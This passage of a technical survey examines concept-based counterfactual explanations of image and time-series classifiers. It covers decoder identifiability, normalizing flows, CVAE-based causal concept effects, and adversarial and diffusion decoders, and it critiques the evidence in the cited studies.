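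The theorem concerns arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a method can exploit. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally learn the right factors. But when Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets, the random seed and the settings mattered more than the method, and they found no way to identify the good models without labels. Labels for gray hair and glasses solve this problem for those two concepts, but not for the residual.

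**Experiments** that set the concept at random do not help in the two-decoder example either. The concept is already independent of the residual, so an experiment would reproduce the two distributions we have. Experiments do help when something unobserved affects both the concept and the residual. Suppose a photographer tosses a coin and asks sitters to put on glasses if it lands heads, and some refuse. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that such a coin, known as an instrument, can make counterfactuals identifiable for a one-dimensional residual. The coin must be independent of $w$ and affect the picture only through the glasses. It must have at least as many outcomes as the concept has values, and it must influence the concept strongly enough. Every concept value must also be possible for every $w$, and the decoder must be smooth and monotone in $w$, as before.

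**Paired examples** address the problem directly. If we saw the same case with both concept values and an unchanged residual, such as (0, 0.5) and (1, 2.5), we could reject $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$. In many dimensions, each pair reveals the counterfactual for only one input, so we need many pairs and some assumption about the inputs in between. Locatello and colleagues mention video as a source of known relations between samples. A video can show the same person with and without glasses, but two portraits taken forty years apart will differ in clothing, camera and pose as well as age.

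**Data from several environments** can replace the assumption that $x$ increases with $w$. Suppose a second environment has the same decoder, but $w$ averages 1 there instead of 0. Among its inputs with $z = 1$, the second number would average 3 under $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and 1 under $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$, so we could tell from the data which decoder is correct. An environment in which $w$ only varied more widely around 0 would not help, because the distribution of $w$ would still be symmetric.

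For a residual with $d$ dimensions, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues give a sufficient condition with $d + 1$ environments $e_0, \dots, e_d$:

$$\det \begin{pmatrix} p(w \mid e_0) & \nabla_w\, p(w \mid e_0) \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ p(w \mid e_d) & \nabla_w\, p(w \mid e_d) \end{pmatrix} \ne 0 \quad \text{for all } w$$

The residual's density and the slope of that density must vary enough between environments. The concepts must also be independent of the residual within each environment, and the decoder must be smooth and invertible. Their proof covers concepts with continuous values, and Braun and colleagues extend it to discrete concepts such as "wears glasses". They require that every concept value occur in every environment and that the environment affect the input only through $w$. A residual of 300 numbers would need 301 environments to meet the condition, though fewer may sometimes be enough.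 In a two-dimensional simulation by Braun and colleagues, the possible counterfactuals of an input filled the whole plane when there was one environment, but shrank to two points with two environments and to a single point with four.

Environments also make assumptions testable, because the residuals a correct decoder recovers must be independent of the concept within each environment. Braun and colleagues applied this test to an HIV trial, with the drug treatment as the concept, two blood cell counts after 20 weeks as $x$, and the counts before treatment defining nine environments. Decoders based on optimal transport and on either ordering of the two counts passed. A version that mirrored the residual for one treatment failed ($p < 10^{-140}$), but the test did not detect rotations of up to 10 degrees. The test can therefore rule out a gross error such as a flip and still accept several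 slightly different decoders.

### When averages are enough

A defender of concept decoders could reply that global explanations need only averages, and that $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ give the same averages. For example, if $h$ is changed to output 1 when the second number exceeds 1, then under both decoders 84 percent of outputs are 1 under do($z$ = 1) and 16 percent are 1 under do($z$ = 0).

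This reply works for some global explanations but not for the scores in the CelebA study. Averages are enough for the whole population and, as Bjøru and colleagues note, for a group defined by concepts that the intervention can't affect. But the CelebA scores cover only people with a given output, such as "young", so they are counterfactual, like the question about rejected loan applicants. In the example, setting $z$ to 1 for the inputs with $z = 0$ and output 0 changes the output for 81 percent of them under $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and for all of them under $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$. These are the two ends of the interval that Tian and Pearl's formula gives, so the formula can't narrow the answer further.

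An analyst can avoid the ambiguity by reporting how the share of "old" outputs would change if everyone had gray hair. But if the concepts are independent of the residual, as the framework assumes, this calculation hardly needs a decoder. The analyst can run $h$ on real pictures with each combination of concepts, average the outputs, and weight the averages with the causal model $M$. The decoder is useful only for rare combinations, such as young women with gray hair, and it had few examples of these to learn from. If the concepts are not independent of the residual, a decoder that assumes they are will reproduce the same wrong averages.

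If the average output under do($z$ = 1) is near 1, the output would have been 1 in nearly every individual case, whichever decoder is right. Likewise, an average near 0 means the output would nearly always have been 0. A local explanation can also hold under both decoders. With the threshold at 1, the input (0, 0.5) becomes (1, 2.5) or (1, 1.5), depending on the decoder, and $h$ outputs 1 for both.

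Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman turn this idea into a check by training a second model to fit the data as well as the original while disagreeing with its counterfactuals as much as possible. In a one-dimensional case that satisfied the monotonicity assumption, the fit worsened as soon as they encouraged disagreement. In a two-dimensional case, the second model kept fitting well until its counterfactuals differed from the original's by about as much as the counterfactuals differed from the observed values. For explanations, one could similarly search for a second decoder that fits the data equally well but changes the output of $h$. Finding one would show that the explanation depends on an arbitrary choice of decoder, but a failed search might only mean that the search was too weak.

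## Mappings that can be inverted exactly

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice between decoders is to use a fixed formula instead of learning one. For pictures, the Fourier transform is such a formula. For example, a row of two pixels with brightness 5 and 1 consists of a constant wave with the value (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and a wave with the value (5 − 1)/2 = 2 whose sign alternates from pixel to pixel. Adding the waves gives back the first pixel as 3 + 2 = 5 and the second as 3 − 2 = 1. A larger picture has as many wave values as pixel values, with frequencies from 0 (uniform brightness) to one oscillation every two pixels. If the wave values are the vocabulary $z$, they determine the whole picture and the residual $w$ is empty.

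### Spatial frequencies as a vocabulary

De Mijolla and colleagues computed Shapley values for these waves on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. They compared a standard classifier with one trained to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that people hardly notice but that make a network misclassify them. The standard classifier was sensitive to high frequencies, which carry fine detail, while the robust one relied on low frequencies, which carry large-scale structure. The standard classifier labeled an adversarially changed photograph of a horse as "ship", and the Shapley values attributed the mistake to high frequencies. The same contrast appeared on larger photographs from ImageNet, where the researchers grouped the waves into 25 frequency bands to shorten the calculation.

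They also explained a network that sorts texture images into 47 classes. For images labelled "banded" and "woven", the scores peaked at particular high frequencies, as expected for regular patterns. A pixel heat map of the same images did not show whether colour, shape or texture mattered.

Whether a frequency counts as a concept depends on the picture. In a photograph of woven cloth, a person can name and recognise "threads about four pixels apart", but in the photograph of the horse, nobody can see how much of a given frequency there is. Conversely, gray hair is easy to see but spread over many frequencies, so no frequency band corresponds to it.

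### ConceptCF: rebuilding a time series from its concepts

Formulas with more familiar terms exist for time series. Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptCF*, accept any set of concepts from which one can rebuild the series exactly, so that $x = \alpha(\alpha^{-1}(x))$ with no residual. They tried the Fourier transform, a related wavelet transform, and a decomposition meant for people without technical training:

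$$x_t = \text{trend} \cdot t + \text{bias} + \text{scale} \cdot (\text{slow}_t + \text{spread}_t \cdot \text{fast}_t)$$

The trend is the slope, the bias is the mean and the scale is the largest amplitude, each a single number. The other three concepts are sequences: the slow waves, the fast fluctuations, and how strongly the fast fluctuations vary at each moment.

A genetic algorithm searches for a change of concepts that changes the network's output. It starts from the most similar training series in a different class, then mixes and mutates 50 candidates for up to 100 rounds. It favours candidates that change few concepts, stay close to the original, resemble the training data and are assigned to the new class with high confidence. The algorithm mutates numbers, such as the scale, by adding random noise. It replaces whole sequences with ones from the training data, because noise on individual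 points would turn slow waves into fast ones. The search always ends with a valid result, because the starting series already has a different class and the best candidates always survive.

In one example, a network had classified five seconds of accelerometer data as "walk". The explanation was that the network would have output "sit" if the scale had been lower and the bias different. Across five datasets, ConceptCF changed between one and two of the six concepts on average. On the movement data, its changed series were closer to the originals than those of five other methods, with an average distance of 0.19 against at least 0.54. On the other four datasets, a method that adjusts individual points stayed closer. Glacier, which edits an autoencoder's internal code, gave the network more confidence in the new class on every dataset (0.93 to 0.99, against 0.64 to 0.93 for ConceptCF).

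Jutte and colleagues also rank ConceptCF first for making few changes, but they count changed concepts for their own method and changed time points or segments for most of the others. Lowering the scale counts as one change for ConceptCF, even though it alters nearly every point in the series. The Fourier version, whose concepts mean little to most people, scored about as well as the version designed for people to understand, so these measures don't show whether an explanation is understandable. Jutte and colleagues suggest testing this with users.

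The condition $x = \alpha(\alpha^{-1}(x))$ guarantees that encoding and then decoding a series returns the same series. It doesn't guarantee that decoding changed concepts and then encoding the result returns those changed concepts. In the decomposition above, doubling the scale while halving "slow" and "spread" leaves the series unchanged, so several lists of concepts decode to the same series. If the algorithm swapped in a slow wave twice as tall, the explanation would mention only the slow wave, but anyone who encoded the new series would probably find a larger scale too. The decomposition turns 250 numbers into more than 750, and a mapping that adds numbers that are free to vary can't be one-to-one in both directions. The Fourier transform doesn't have this problem, because each picture or series has exactly one set of wave values.

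### Coupling layers and normalizing flows

A mapping for concepts like "gray hair" has to be learned from data, because no formula computes them from pixels. A normalizing flow is an exactly invertible neural network that turns data into numbers with a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. *How Generative Models Generate* (2026) contrasts flows with the decoders of ordinary variational autoencoders and the generators of adversarial networks, which aren't guaranteed to have an inverse.

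Most flows consist of coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two parts, keeps one unchanged, and scales and shifts the other by amounts that depend on the unchanged part. For example, if the input is (1, 2), the layer keeps the 1, and two small networks take it as input and return a scale of 2 and a shift of 1. The output is (1, 2 × 2 + 1) = (1, 5). To recover the input, we give the 1 from the output to the same two networks, get the same scale and shift, and compute (5 − 1)/2 = 2. We never have to invert the small networks, so they can be as complicated as we like, provided that the scale is never zero.

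The next layer keeps the second number and changes the first. With a scale of 3 and a shift of −1, for example, (1, 5) becomes (2, 5). After enough layers, every output number can depend on every input number in a complicated way, and we can still undo the layers in reverse order. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) uses RealNVP, a flow of this kind, to estimate how probable an input is.

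Training makes the observed data as probable as possible. If $p_0$ is the standard normal density, the change-of-variables formula gives the log-density of an input:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_0\big(\alpha^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial \alpha^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is larger when the encoder puts the data near zero, where the normal density is highest. The determinant in the second term measures how much the encoder stretches the space around $x$. Suppose the data are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, and the encoder multiplies them by $c$. The first term alone is highest at $c = 0$, which destroys all the information. The second term, $\log c$, falls without limit as $c$ approaches 0, and the average of the sum is highest at $c = 1/4$. The encoded data then have a standard deviation of 1, which matches the standard normal distribution.

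This determinant takes a lot of computation for a general network with thousands of inputs. Coupling layers have their odd design mainly because it makes the determinant easy to compute. The determinant of one layer is the product of its scales, which is 2 in the first example, and the determinant of a stack is the product of its layers' determinants.

The inverse is exact in theory but can be unstable on a computer, as *Generative Modeling* (2025) notes for common architectures. Inverting a scale of 0.00000001, for instance, would magnify any rounding error a hundred million times. *NFMap* (2026), which uses a flow to draw two-dimensional maps of data, prevents this by keeping every scale between about 0.37 and 2.7.

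### The invertible interpretation network

Flows entered concept-based explanation through Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*. They applied a flow to the activations of a hidden layer, $f_\ell(x)$, and not to the picture itself:

$$\alpha_\ell^{-1}\big(f_\ell(x)\big) = (z_1, \dots, z_K, w)$$

The subscript indicates that this decoder produces activations instead of an input. Each concept $z_k$ is a group of several numbers. The residual $w$ holds the properties that the concepts don't cover, since nobody can supply examples for every property that the layer encodes. One can change a concept, decode, and run the remaining layers on the new activations without retraining the network.

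The flow needs to know which numbers should stand for which concept, and it learns this from pairs of pictures. To define "digit", Esser and colleagues used pairs that show the same digit but otherwise differ. For a pair $a$, $b$ that shares concept $k$, training assumes a correlation of 0.9 between $z_k^a$ and $z_k^b$ and no correlation between any of the other numbers. Up to a constant, the flow minimises

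$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\lVert z^a\rVert^2 + \lVert w^a\rVert^2 + \lVert w^b\rVert^2 + \sum_{j \ne k}\lVert z_j^b\rVert^2 + \frac{\lVert z_k^b - 0.9\,z_k^a\rVert^2}{1 - 0.9^2}\Big) - \log|\det J^a| - \log|\det J^b|$$

where $J^a$ and $J^b$ are the encoder's derivatives at the two sets of activations. If $z_k$ is a single number that equals 1 for both pictures, the fraction is 0.01/0.19, or about 0.05. If it is 1 for one picture and −1 for the other, the fraction is 3.61/0.19 = 19. The flow therefore moves whatever the pictures have in common into $z_k$.

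Where suitable pairs did not exist, the researchers made them. To define "roundness", a user supplied two sketches, one with round curves and one with angular ones, and a style-transfer program redrew every training picture in both styles. These pairs are close to the paired examples that help identify a decoder, but only if the program changes nothing except roundness.

A flow can't create or remove dimensions, so the sizes of all the groups must add up to the size of the layer. Esser and colleagues set each size according to how strongly the activations of paired pictures correlate. They compared two networks with 64 activations each on handwritten digits in random colours. An autoencoder, which has to reproduce the picture, got 12 dimensions for the digit and 19 for the colour. A digit classifier got 22 for the digit and 11 for the colour, which is consistent with its not needing colour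 to classify digits.

The researchers then varied one concept at a time in the digit classifier, which was about 97 percent accurate. Changing the colour hardly affected its output, while changing the digit often did. In a ResNet-50 that classifies animal faces, changing the gray level had little effect, but changing the roundness of the contours frequently changed the class. The colour result is a good check of the method because the colours were random, so a good classifier's output should not depend on them, whereas the animal faces had no known answer to check against.

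Esser and colleagues also trained a flow on face portraits without any pairs. They then computed a "beard" direction as the average difference between faces with and without beards. Moving along it also changed the person's gender in three of the four examples shown. They attribute this to the strong correlation between beards and gender in CelebA.

### Recovering what a network has discarded

A flow on a hidden layer can only rearrange the information the layer contains. If the classifier has discarded the background colour by then, the flow cannot recover the complete picture from that layer alone. Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, therefore added a second source of information, an autoencoder trained on the pictures. Its encoder compresses a picture into a code $u$, and its decoder $D$ turns the code back into a picture. For portraits of 128 by 128 pixels, $u$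 has 128 numbers.

One flow then separates the part of $u$ that the layer $f_\ell$ retains from the part it discards. Its coupling layers work as before, except that the small networks that set the scales and shifts also take the activations $f_\ell(x)$ as input. The output $v$ follows a standard normal distribution whatever the activations are, so ideally it holds only what the layer has discarded. We can draw many random values of $v$ for the same activations and decode each one into a picture. The rest of the network should process all these pictures in the same way, and the differences among them show what the layer discards.

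Rombach and colleagues applied this to FaceNet, a face-recognition network, with 250 samples for each of 100 portraits. Samples for deeper layers varied more, especially in pose, as they should for a network meant to recognise people from any angle. But glasses stayed in place at every depth, so FaceNet appears to represent them as part of a person's identity.

They also followed a small network, SqueezeNet, while it learned to classify coloured digits. After 4,000 training steps, its activations explained 38 percent of the variation in background colour and under 3 percent of the variation in the digit. After 36,000 steps, the figures were under 3 percent for the background and 36 percent for the digit. The network had discarded most of the colour information before its last layer, rather than keeping it and ignoring it there.

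In another test, they gave a standard ImageNet classifier pictures that contained only a texture. Pictures they sampled from its activations showed complete objects of the corresponding class, which supports the view that such networks recognise objects largely by texture. A copy trained on pictures with altered textures did not behave this way.

A second flow, trained on pairs like the earlier one, splits the code $u$ into concepts and a residual. Together with the picture decoder it gives a complete mapping from concepts to pixels. If $e$ is this flow, then

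$$\alpha(z, w) = D\big(e^{-1}(z, w)\big)$$

Rombach and colleagues used it to edit hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smile in CelebA portraits, and measured how far each edit moved FaceNet's output. Gender and glasses had the largest effects. The glasses result agrees with the sampling experiment, but the gender result is harder to interpret because every gender edit they show also changed hair length, which was not in the vocabulary.

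They regard the change in hair length as an advantage over StarGAN, whose edits they found more local and less natural. They also observed that changing the beard concept had no effect on women's faces, and suggest that the model has learned the correct causal structure, in which gender affects beards and not the reverse. A simpler explanation is that training requires the concepts to be independent, but beards and gender are not independent in CelebA. A flow can satisfy the requirement if "beard" comes to mean "has a beard, if male", which leaves women's faces unchanged. It could satisfy the requirement equally well if "gender" came to mean "is male, if there is no beard". The beard edit also has a drawback for someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on beards, because it does nothing for half of all people and gives no warning of this.

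### What followed

Later researchers applied flows to other kinds of data. *CeFlow* (2023) uses one to find counterfactual explanations for tabular data. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) attaches a flow to a text autoencoder without retraining the autoencoder, much as Esser and colleagues did for images, so that users can edit a sentence through its code. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) describes a concept in words and uses a continuous flow, defined by a differential equation, to move a language model's activations towards that concept. It aims to control the text the model writes rather than explain the model's outputs.

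In *From Core to Detail*, Galperin and Köthe (2026) tested how much invertibility contributes to an explanation. They trained flows on 28-by-28-pixel CelebA portraits several times with different random seeds, and counted how many of the 2,352 coordinates reappeared from one run to the next. For an ordinary flow, no coordinates reappeared, because of the rotation problem described earlier.

They then added a penalty. If $J_i$ is the change in the picture per unit change in coordinate $i$, and $J$ is the matrix with these columns, the penalty is

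$$\sum_i \log\lVert J_i\rVert - \log|\det J|$$

which is zero only when all the $J_i$ are perpendicular to each other. For two coordinates that change a two-pixel picture by (1, 0) and (1, 1), it is $\log\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.35. With the penalty, and still without labels or pairs, about 121 coordinates reappeared after 300 passes through the data and 154 after 500. Some of them affect recognisable things, such as head pose or the direction of gaze. Others are generic wave patterns in areas like the background, so a coordinate can be reproducible and still have no name.

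A more serious warning comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They asked language models to complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. A simple algorithm for this task stores the order of the names in one variable. They trained an invertible network to rearrange a model's activations so that swapping a few coordinates between two sentences had the same effect on the output as swapping this variable in the algorithm. With a flexible enough invertible network, this worked perfectly even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a suitable rearrangement exists for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task.

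A flexible invertible map can thus add computation, and the explanation will attribute it to the network. Esser and colleagues' design is less prone to this because it learns from pairs of pictures without using the network's outputs. But an analyst who kept adjusting such a map until the outputs changed as expected could probably get the expected explanation from an untrained network too. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. This favors simple maps, though a network may encode some information nonlinearly.

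### Yes-or-no concepts and the step to pixels

A flow is also poorly suited to concepts that are either present or absent. It represents "glasses" as a group of continuous numbers, so do(glasses = 1) doesn't specify a single value. Rombach and colleagues copy these numbers from another portrait, and two portraits with different glasses could lead to different outputs for the same face. Galperin and Köthe add that flows struggle when the data fall into separate clusters, such as different digits, because a smooth map has to stretch one connected normal distribution across the gaps. Portraits are easier because they all belong to one class.

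A flow needs data that fill the whole space, but real pictures do not, so Galperin and Köthe add noise to the pixels, and Rombach and colleagues add it to the code $u$. A flow that works directly on pixels must also keep as many numbers as there are pixel values, which is 49,152 for a colour portrait of 128 by 128 pixels. Galperin and Köthe used pictures of up to 64 by 64 pixels as a proof of concept.

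Rombach and colleagues avoid this drawback by first compressing each portrait to 128 numbers, but the compression has no exact inverse. Their flow converts between $u$ and the concepts without loss, but the picture decoder $D$ must fill in whatever the 128 numbers omit. If the rebuilt portrait lacks a faint wrinkle that the classifier relied on, the flow's exact inverse can't restore it.

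## Learned decoders that can be inverted only approximately

Most learned decoders for pictures lose something between an input and its rebuilt copy. The simplest kind that accepts concept labels is the conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE). Its encoder takes an input $x$ with its labels $z$ and returns a normal distribution for each number in the residual $w$. The decoder takes the labels and a random sample of $w$ from these distributions, and rebuilds the input. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

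$$-E_{q(w \mid x, z)}\big[\log p(x \mid z, w)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid x, z)\,\|\,p(w)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(w)$ is a standard normal. The first term is large if the rebuilt input differs from the original. The second term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the standard normal. For a single number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, it equals $\frac{1}{2}(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma^2)$. This is 0 for $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, and about 2.3 for $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. If it is 0 for every input, $w$ contains no information about $x$, so the encoder can store details of $x$ only by raising this term above 0.

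This penalty pushes concepts out of the residual. The decoder already receives $z$, so storing the same information in $w$ raises the second term without improving the rebuilt picture. If half of all portraits show glasses, a residual that also recorded the glasses would add at least $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, to the average penalty. If only one portrait in a hundred shows them, the added penalty can be as low as 0.056, so training may only weakly push a rare concept out of the residual.

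The same penalty makes reconstruction lossy. In a linear autoencoder with a pixel noise variance of 1, a detail whose variance across the dataset is $v$ is reconstructed at $1 - 1/v$ of its size if $v$ is above 1, and disappears otherwise. A detail with a variance of 4 keeps three quarters of its size, and one with a variance of 0.5 is lost, however much $h$ depends on it. Real autoencoders aren't linear, but they also tend to keep what varies a lot across many pixels and blur the rest.

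Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, fitted concept vectors, as in TCAV, to an ordinary autoencoder's codes for chest X-rays. They moved each X-ray's code along a vector, decoded it, and compared the changed pixels with the area that annotators had marked. The overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match, was 0.36 for an enlarged heart, 0.06 for a mass and 0.0004 for a nodule. An older method, which follows a classifier's gradient instead of a concept vector, scored 0.29, 0.14 and 0.009. Maksudov and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder can't reproduce small findings well enough. They add that using the same vector for every patient is a problem for small findings because their location varies, whereas an enlarged heart is always in about the same place.

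### The causal concept effect

The best-known test of a CVAE as a concept decoder comes from Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. They define the effect of a yes-or-no concept as

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(z_i, h) = E\big[h(x) \mid do(z_i = 1)\big] - E\big[h(x) \mid do(z_i = 0)\big]$$

It is a global explanation, and it measures a direct effect because the other concepts stay fixed. For a concept with more than two values, it compares one value with each of the others and averages the results.

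They estimate it in two ways. For the decoder-only estimate, they draw a random $w$ from the standard normal, decode it once with the concept and once without, and average the difference in $h$'s output over many draws. For the encoder-decoder estimate, they encode a real picture, flip the concept, decode, and compare $h$'s output for the new picture with its output for the original. Only the second method can explain a particular picture. In both, the decoder also receives the picture's class label.

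In two of the four datasets, the researchers built the pictures themselves and trained classifiers to sort them into two classes. The first contains horizontal and vertical bars, with colour as the concept. In the second, they pasted an object into photographs of bathrooms and showers, always at the same size and in the same place, and the concept was whether the object was there. They chose these two scenes because classifiers confuse them. With scenes that are easy to tell apart, the classifier ignored the object. They could make exact counterfactuals for both datasets, so they knew the true effects:

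| Pictures | Share with concept, by class | True effect | Decoder only | Encoder and decoder | No intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bars | 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| bars | 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| bars | 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| bars | 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| scenes | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
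| scenes | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| scenes | 95% / 5% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| scenes | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |

The first class is "horizontal" for the bars, with red as the concept, and "bathroom" for the scenes. The "no intervention" column compares real pictures with and without the concept. Its value in the first row is 0.21, even though the classifier ignores colour, because 60 percent of the red bars are horizontal but only 40 percent of the green ones are. TCAV scores count only the signs of derivatives, so the comparison with TCAV is not quite fair, but a score of 0.76 where the true effect is zero would mislead most users.

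The third dataset contains handwritten digits, each tinted with a colour typical of its class. Goyal and colleagues made seven versions, from strongly to weakly biased, across which the true effect of colour fell from 0.094 to 0.058. Both estimates were within 0.005 of the truth in every version, while the comparison without intervention gave values falling from 0.154 to 0.118. An encoder built from convolutional layers, which suit pictures, gave estimates 8 to 49 percent closer to the truth than an encoder built from plain layers.

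For the fourth dataset, CelebA, the classifier predicted gender and the concept was blond hair. CelebA has no true counterfactuals, so Goyal and colleagues used pictures edited by StarGAN as the reference. When 99 percent of the women and 1 percent of the men in the training data were blond, the StarGAN reference effect was 0.523, the encoder-decoder estimate was 0.513, and the decoder-only estimate was 0.585. The encoder-decoder estimate was within 0.010 of the reference in all five versions.

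This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers computed the reference the same way, by comparing each original with an edited copy, and StarGAN was also trained on CelebA. If both generators lengthened the hair or added makeup along with the blond colour, the two estimates would agree and both be wrong. On the bars and scenes, where the true effect was known, this method often found half of it or less.

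### Why encoding can fail where sampling works

Goyal and colleagues don't explain this gap. The encoder route may have worked for one class and failed for the other, which would fit the numbers. In the 99/50 split for bars, the classifier trained on vertical bars of both colours, so it should recognise them in either, and nearly all of the effect of 0.39 must come from horizontal bars. If flipping the colour worked only for vertical bars, the estimates in the last three rows for bars would be about 0.29, 0.24 and slightly above 0. The actual values were 0.30, 0.26 and 0.04. For the scenes, the pattern fits if the route worked for bathrooms and failed for showers. Without results for each class, this explanation remains a guess.

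We can also expect trouble for more general reasons. The decoder-only estimate is an average, so it can be right even if every individual pair is wrong, as with $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$. The encoder route also needs the right residual for each real picture. If that residual still contains a trace of red, it conflicts with our request for green, and the decoder's output may match the residual instead. A random $w$ avoids this conflict because it doesn't come from an existing picture.

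Goyal and colleagues also compare a sharp original with an edited picture that the decoder has blurred, so the difference they measure includes any effect of the blur on $h$. Comparing the edited picture with an unedited reconstruction would remove most of this error, but the explanation would then be about the reconstruction instead of the original.

They propose two diagnostic tests for datasets where the true effects are unknown. In one, the concept is the class label, which should have a large effect on a good classifier. Its effect on the coloured digits was 0.152. The maximum is 0.2, because moving all of the probability from one digit to another changes two of the ten outputs by 1 each. The other test adds a random label that corresponds to nothing in the picture. Its effect should be zero, and was measured at 0.003.

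Passing both tests is not strong reassurance, though failing either would be a clear warning. A decoder that also lengthened hair whenever it made the hair blond could pass both, since neither test involves two correlated concepts. Goyal and colleagues also report the tests only for the coloured digits, where both estimates were already accurate, so we don't know whether the tests would have detected the failure on the bars.

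### Adversarial decoders

When one concept is changed, a deep structural causal model also updates the concepts downstream of it, whereas CaCE keeps the other concepts fixed. The deep model uses neural networks for the equations in $M$ and for the decoder $\alpha$, and otherwise computes counterfactuals as described earlier. DeepSCM, an early system of this kind, uses a CVAE to model the image.

*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) replaces the CVAE with an adversarial decoder to get sharper pictures. A generator turns labels and a random residual $w$ into a picture, and an encoder turns a real picture and its labels into a $w$. A discriminator takes a picture, its labels and its $w$, and is trained to classify whether the combination came from the generator or the encoder. The generator and encoder are trained to make the two kinds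 of combination indistinguishable. If this succeeds completely, the encoder is the inverse of the generator, but in practice faces that are encoded and then regenerated differ visibly from the originals.

To reduce the difference, Dash and colleagues adopted a stronger generator, froze it after training, and trained the encoder further on reconstruction alone. The mean squared error of the rebuilt faces fell from 0.177 to 0.103. They also decoded random residuals and encoded the results, and the average error in $w$ fell from 1.94 to 0.94, which is still poor. If this is an average over the numbers in $w$, which follow a standard normal, an encoder that always output 0 would have an error of 0.80. The encoder does not recover the residual that produced the original face, though the rebuilt face may still look similar because different residuals can decode to nearly the same picture.

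For this reason they compare $h$'s output for the edited face with its output for the rebuilt one, since both share the same $w$. They measure a classifier's bias as the share of faces for which an edit changes the output from 0 to 1, minus the share for which it changes the output from 1 to 0. For a network that predicts "attractive", the bias was 0.018 for black hair alone, 0.158 for black hair with pale skin, and −0.009 for mirroring the picture. They then trained the network further to give both versions of a face the same output. This cut the bias for black hair with pale skin to 0.032, and accuracy fell only from 82.6 to 82.3 percent.

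On handwritten digits with known thickness and brightness, the adversarial decoder had a larger median error than DeepSCM for thickness (0.41 against 0.25) and a smaller one for brightness (10.7 against 12.5). On faces, DeepSCM changed hair colour only partly and failed to add a fringe. Dash and colleagues nevertheless call their own system an early prototype, unsuitable for deployment.

*GLANCE* (Kori, Glocker and Toni, 2022) trains an adversarial decoder to reconstruct the image from the classifier's own features instead of a separate encoding. The decoder can rebuild only what those features retain, so the loss of information is deliberate. An earring missing from the reconstruction suggests that the classifier discards earrings, provided the decoder is good enough to draw them.

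### Diffusion decoders

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes a picture with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1 - a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from 1, a clean picture, to nearly 0 at the last step $T$, where almost only noise is left. A network $n(x_t, t, z)$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture and the concept labels. To generate a picture, we start from pure noise and repeat

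$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1 - a_t}\;n(x_t, t, z)}{\sqrt{a_t}} + \sqrt{1 - a_{t-1}}\;n(x_t, t, z)$$

The fraction is the network's current estimate of the clean picture, and the last term puts back slightly less noise than before. This version is deterministic, so we can run it backwards from a real picture, using the picture's original concepts, until we reach a noise map $x_T$, which is the residual $w$. Running forwards from $x_T$ with new concepts gives the counterfactual.

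The noise map has as many numbers as the picture, so there is no compression. The inverse is still approximate, because undoing a step exactly requires the noise predicted for the noisier picture, which is what we are trying to find. The method uses the noise predicted for the current picture instead, which is accurate only if the steps are small.

If $x$ is a single number and the steps are small enough, the paths of two inputs with the same concepts can't cross. The decoder then always increases with $w$, so the method would select $\alpha_{\text{shift}}$ over $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ even if $\alpha_{\text{flip}}$ were true. In many dimensions, the method also selects one decoder without evidence that it is the right one.

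*Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines a noise map with a small code that has one number per concept. An encoder predicts the code from the picture, labels keep each number tied to its concept, and a known causal graph links the concepts. On pictures of a pendulum, a lamp and a shadow, changing the pendulum's angle gave an average error of 0.136 in the shadow's length, compared with 0.550 for the same kind of model without the causal graph. Since both models use a diffusion decoder, the improvement comes mainly from $M$, not $\alpha$.

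Komanduri and colleagues write that they obtain the noise map with the deterministic backward run, but their published algorithm instead adds fresh random noise to the picture. This noise leaves almost nothing of the picture at step $T$, so an edited digit would keep little except its thickness and brightness. Their main accuracy measure checks only the concepts, so it would not reveal this loss.

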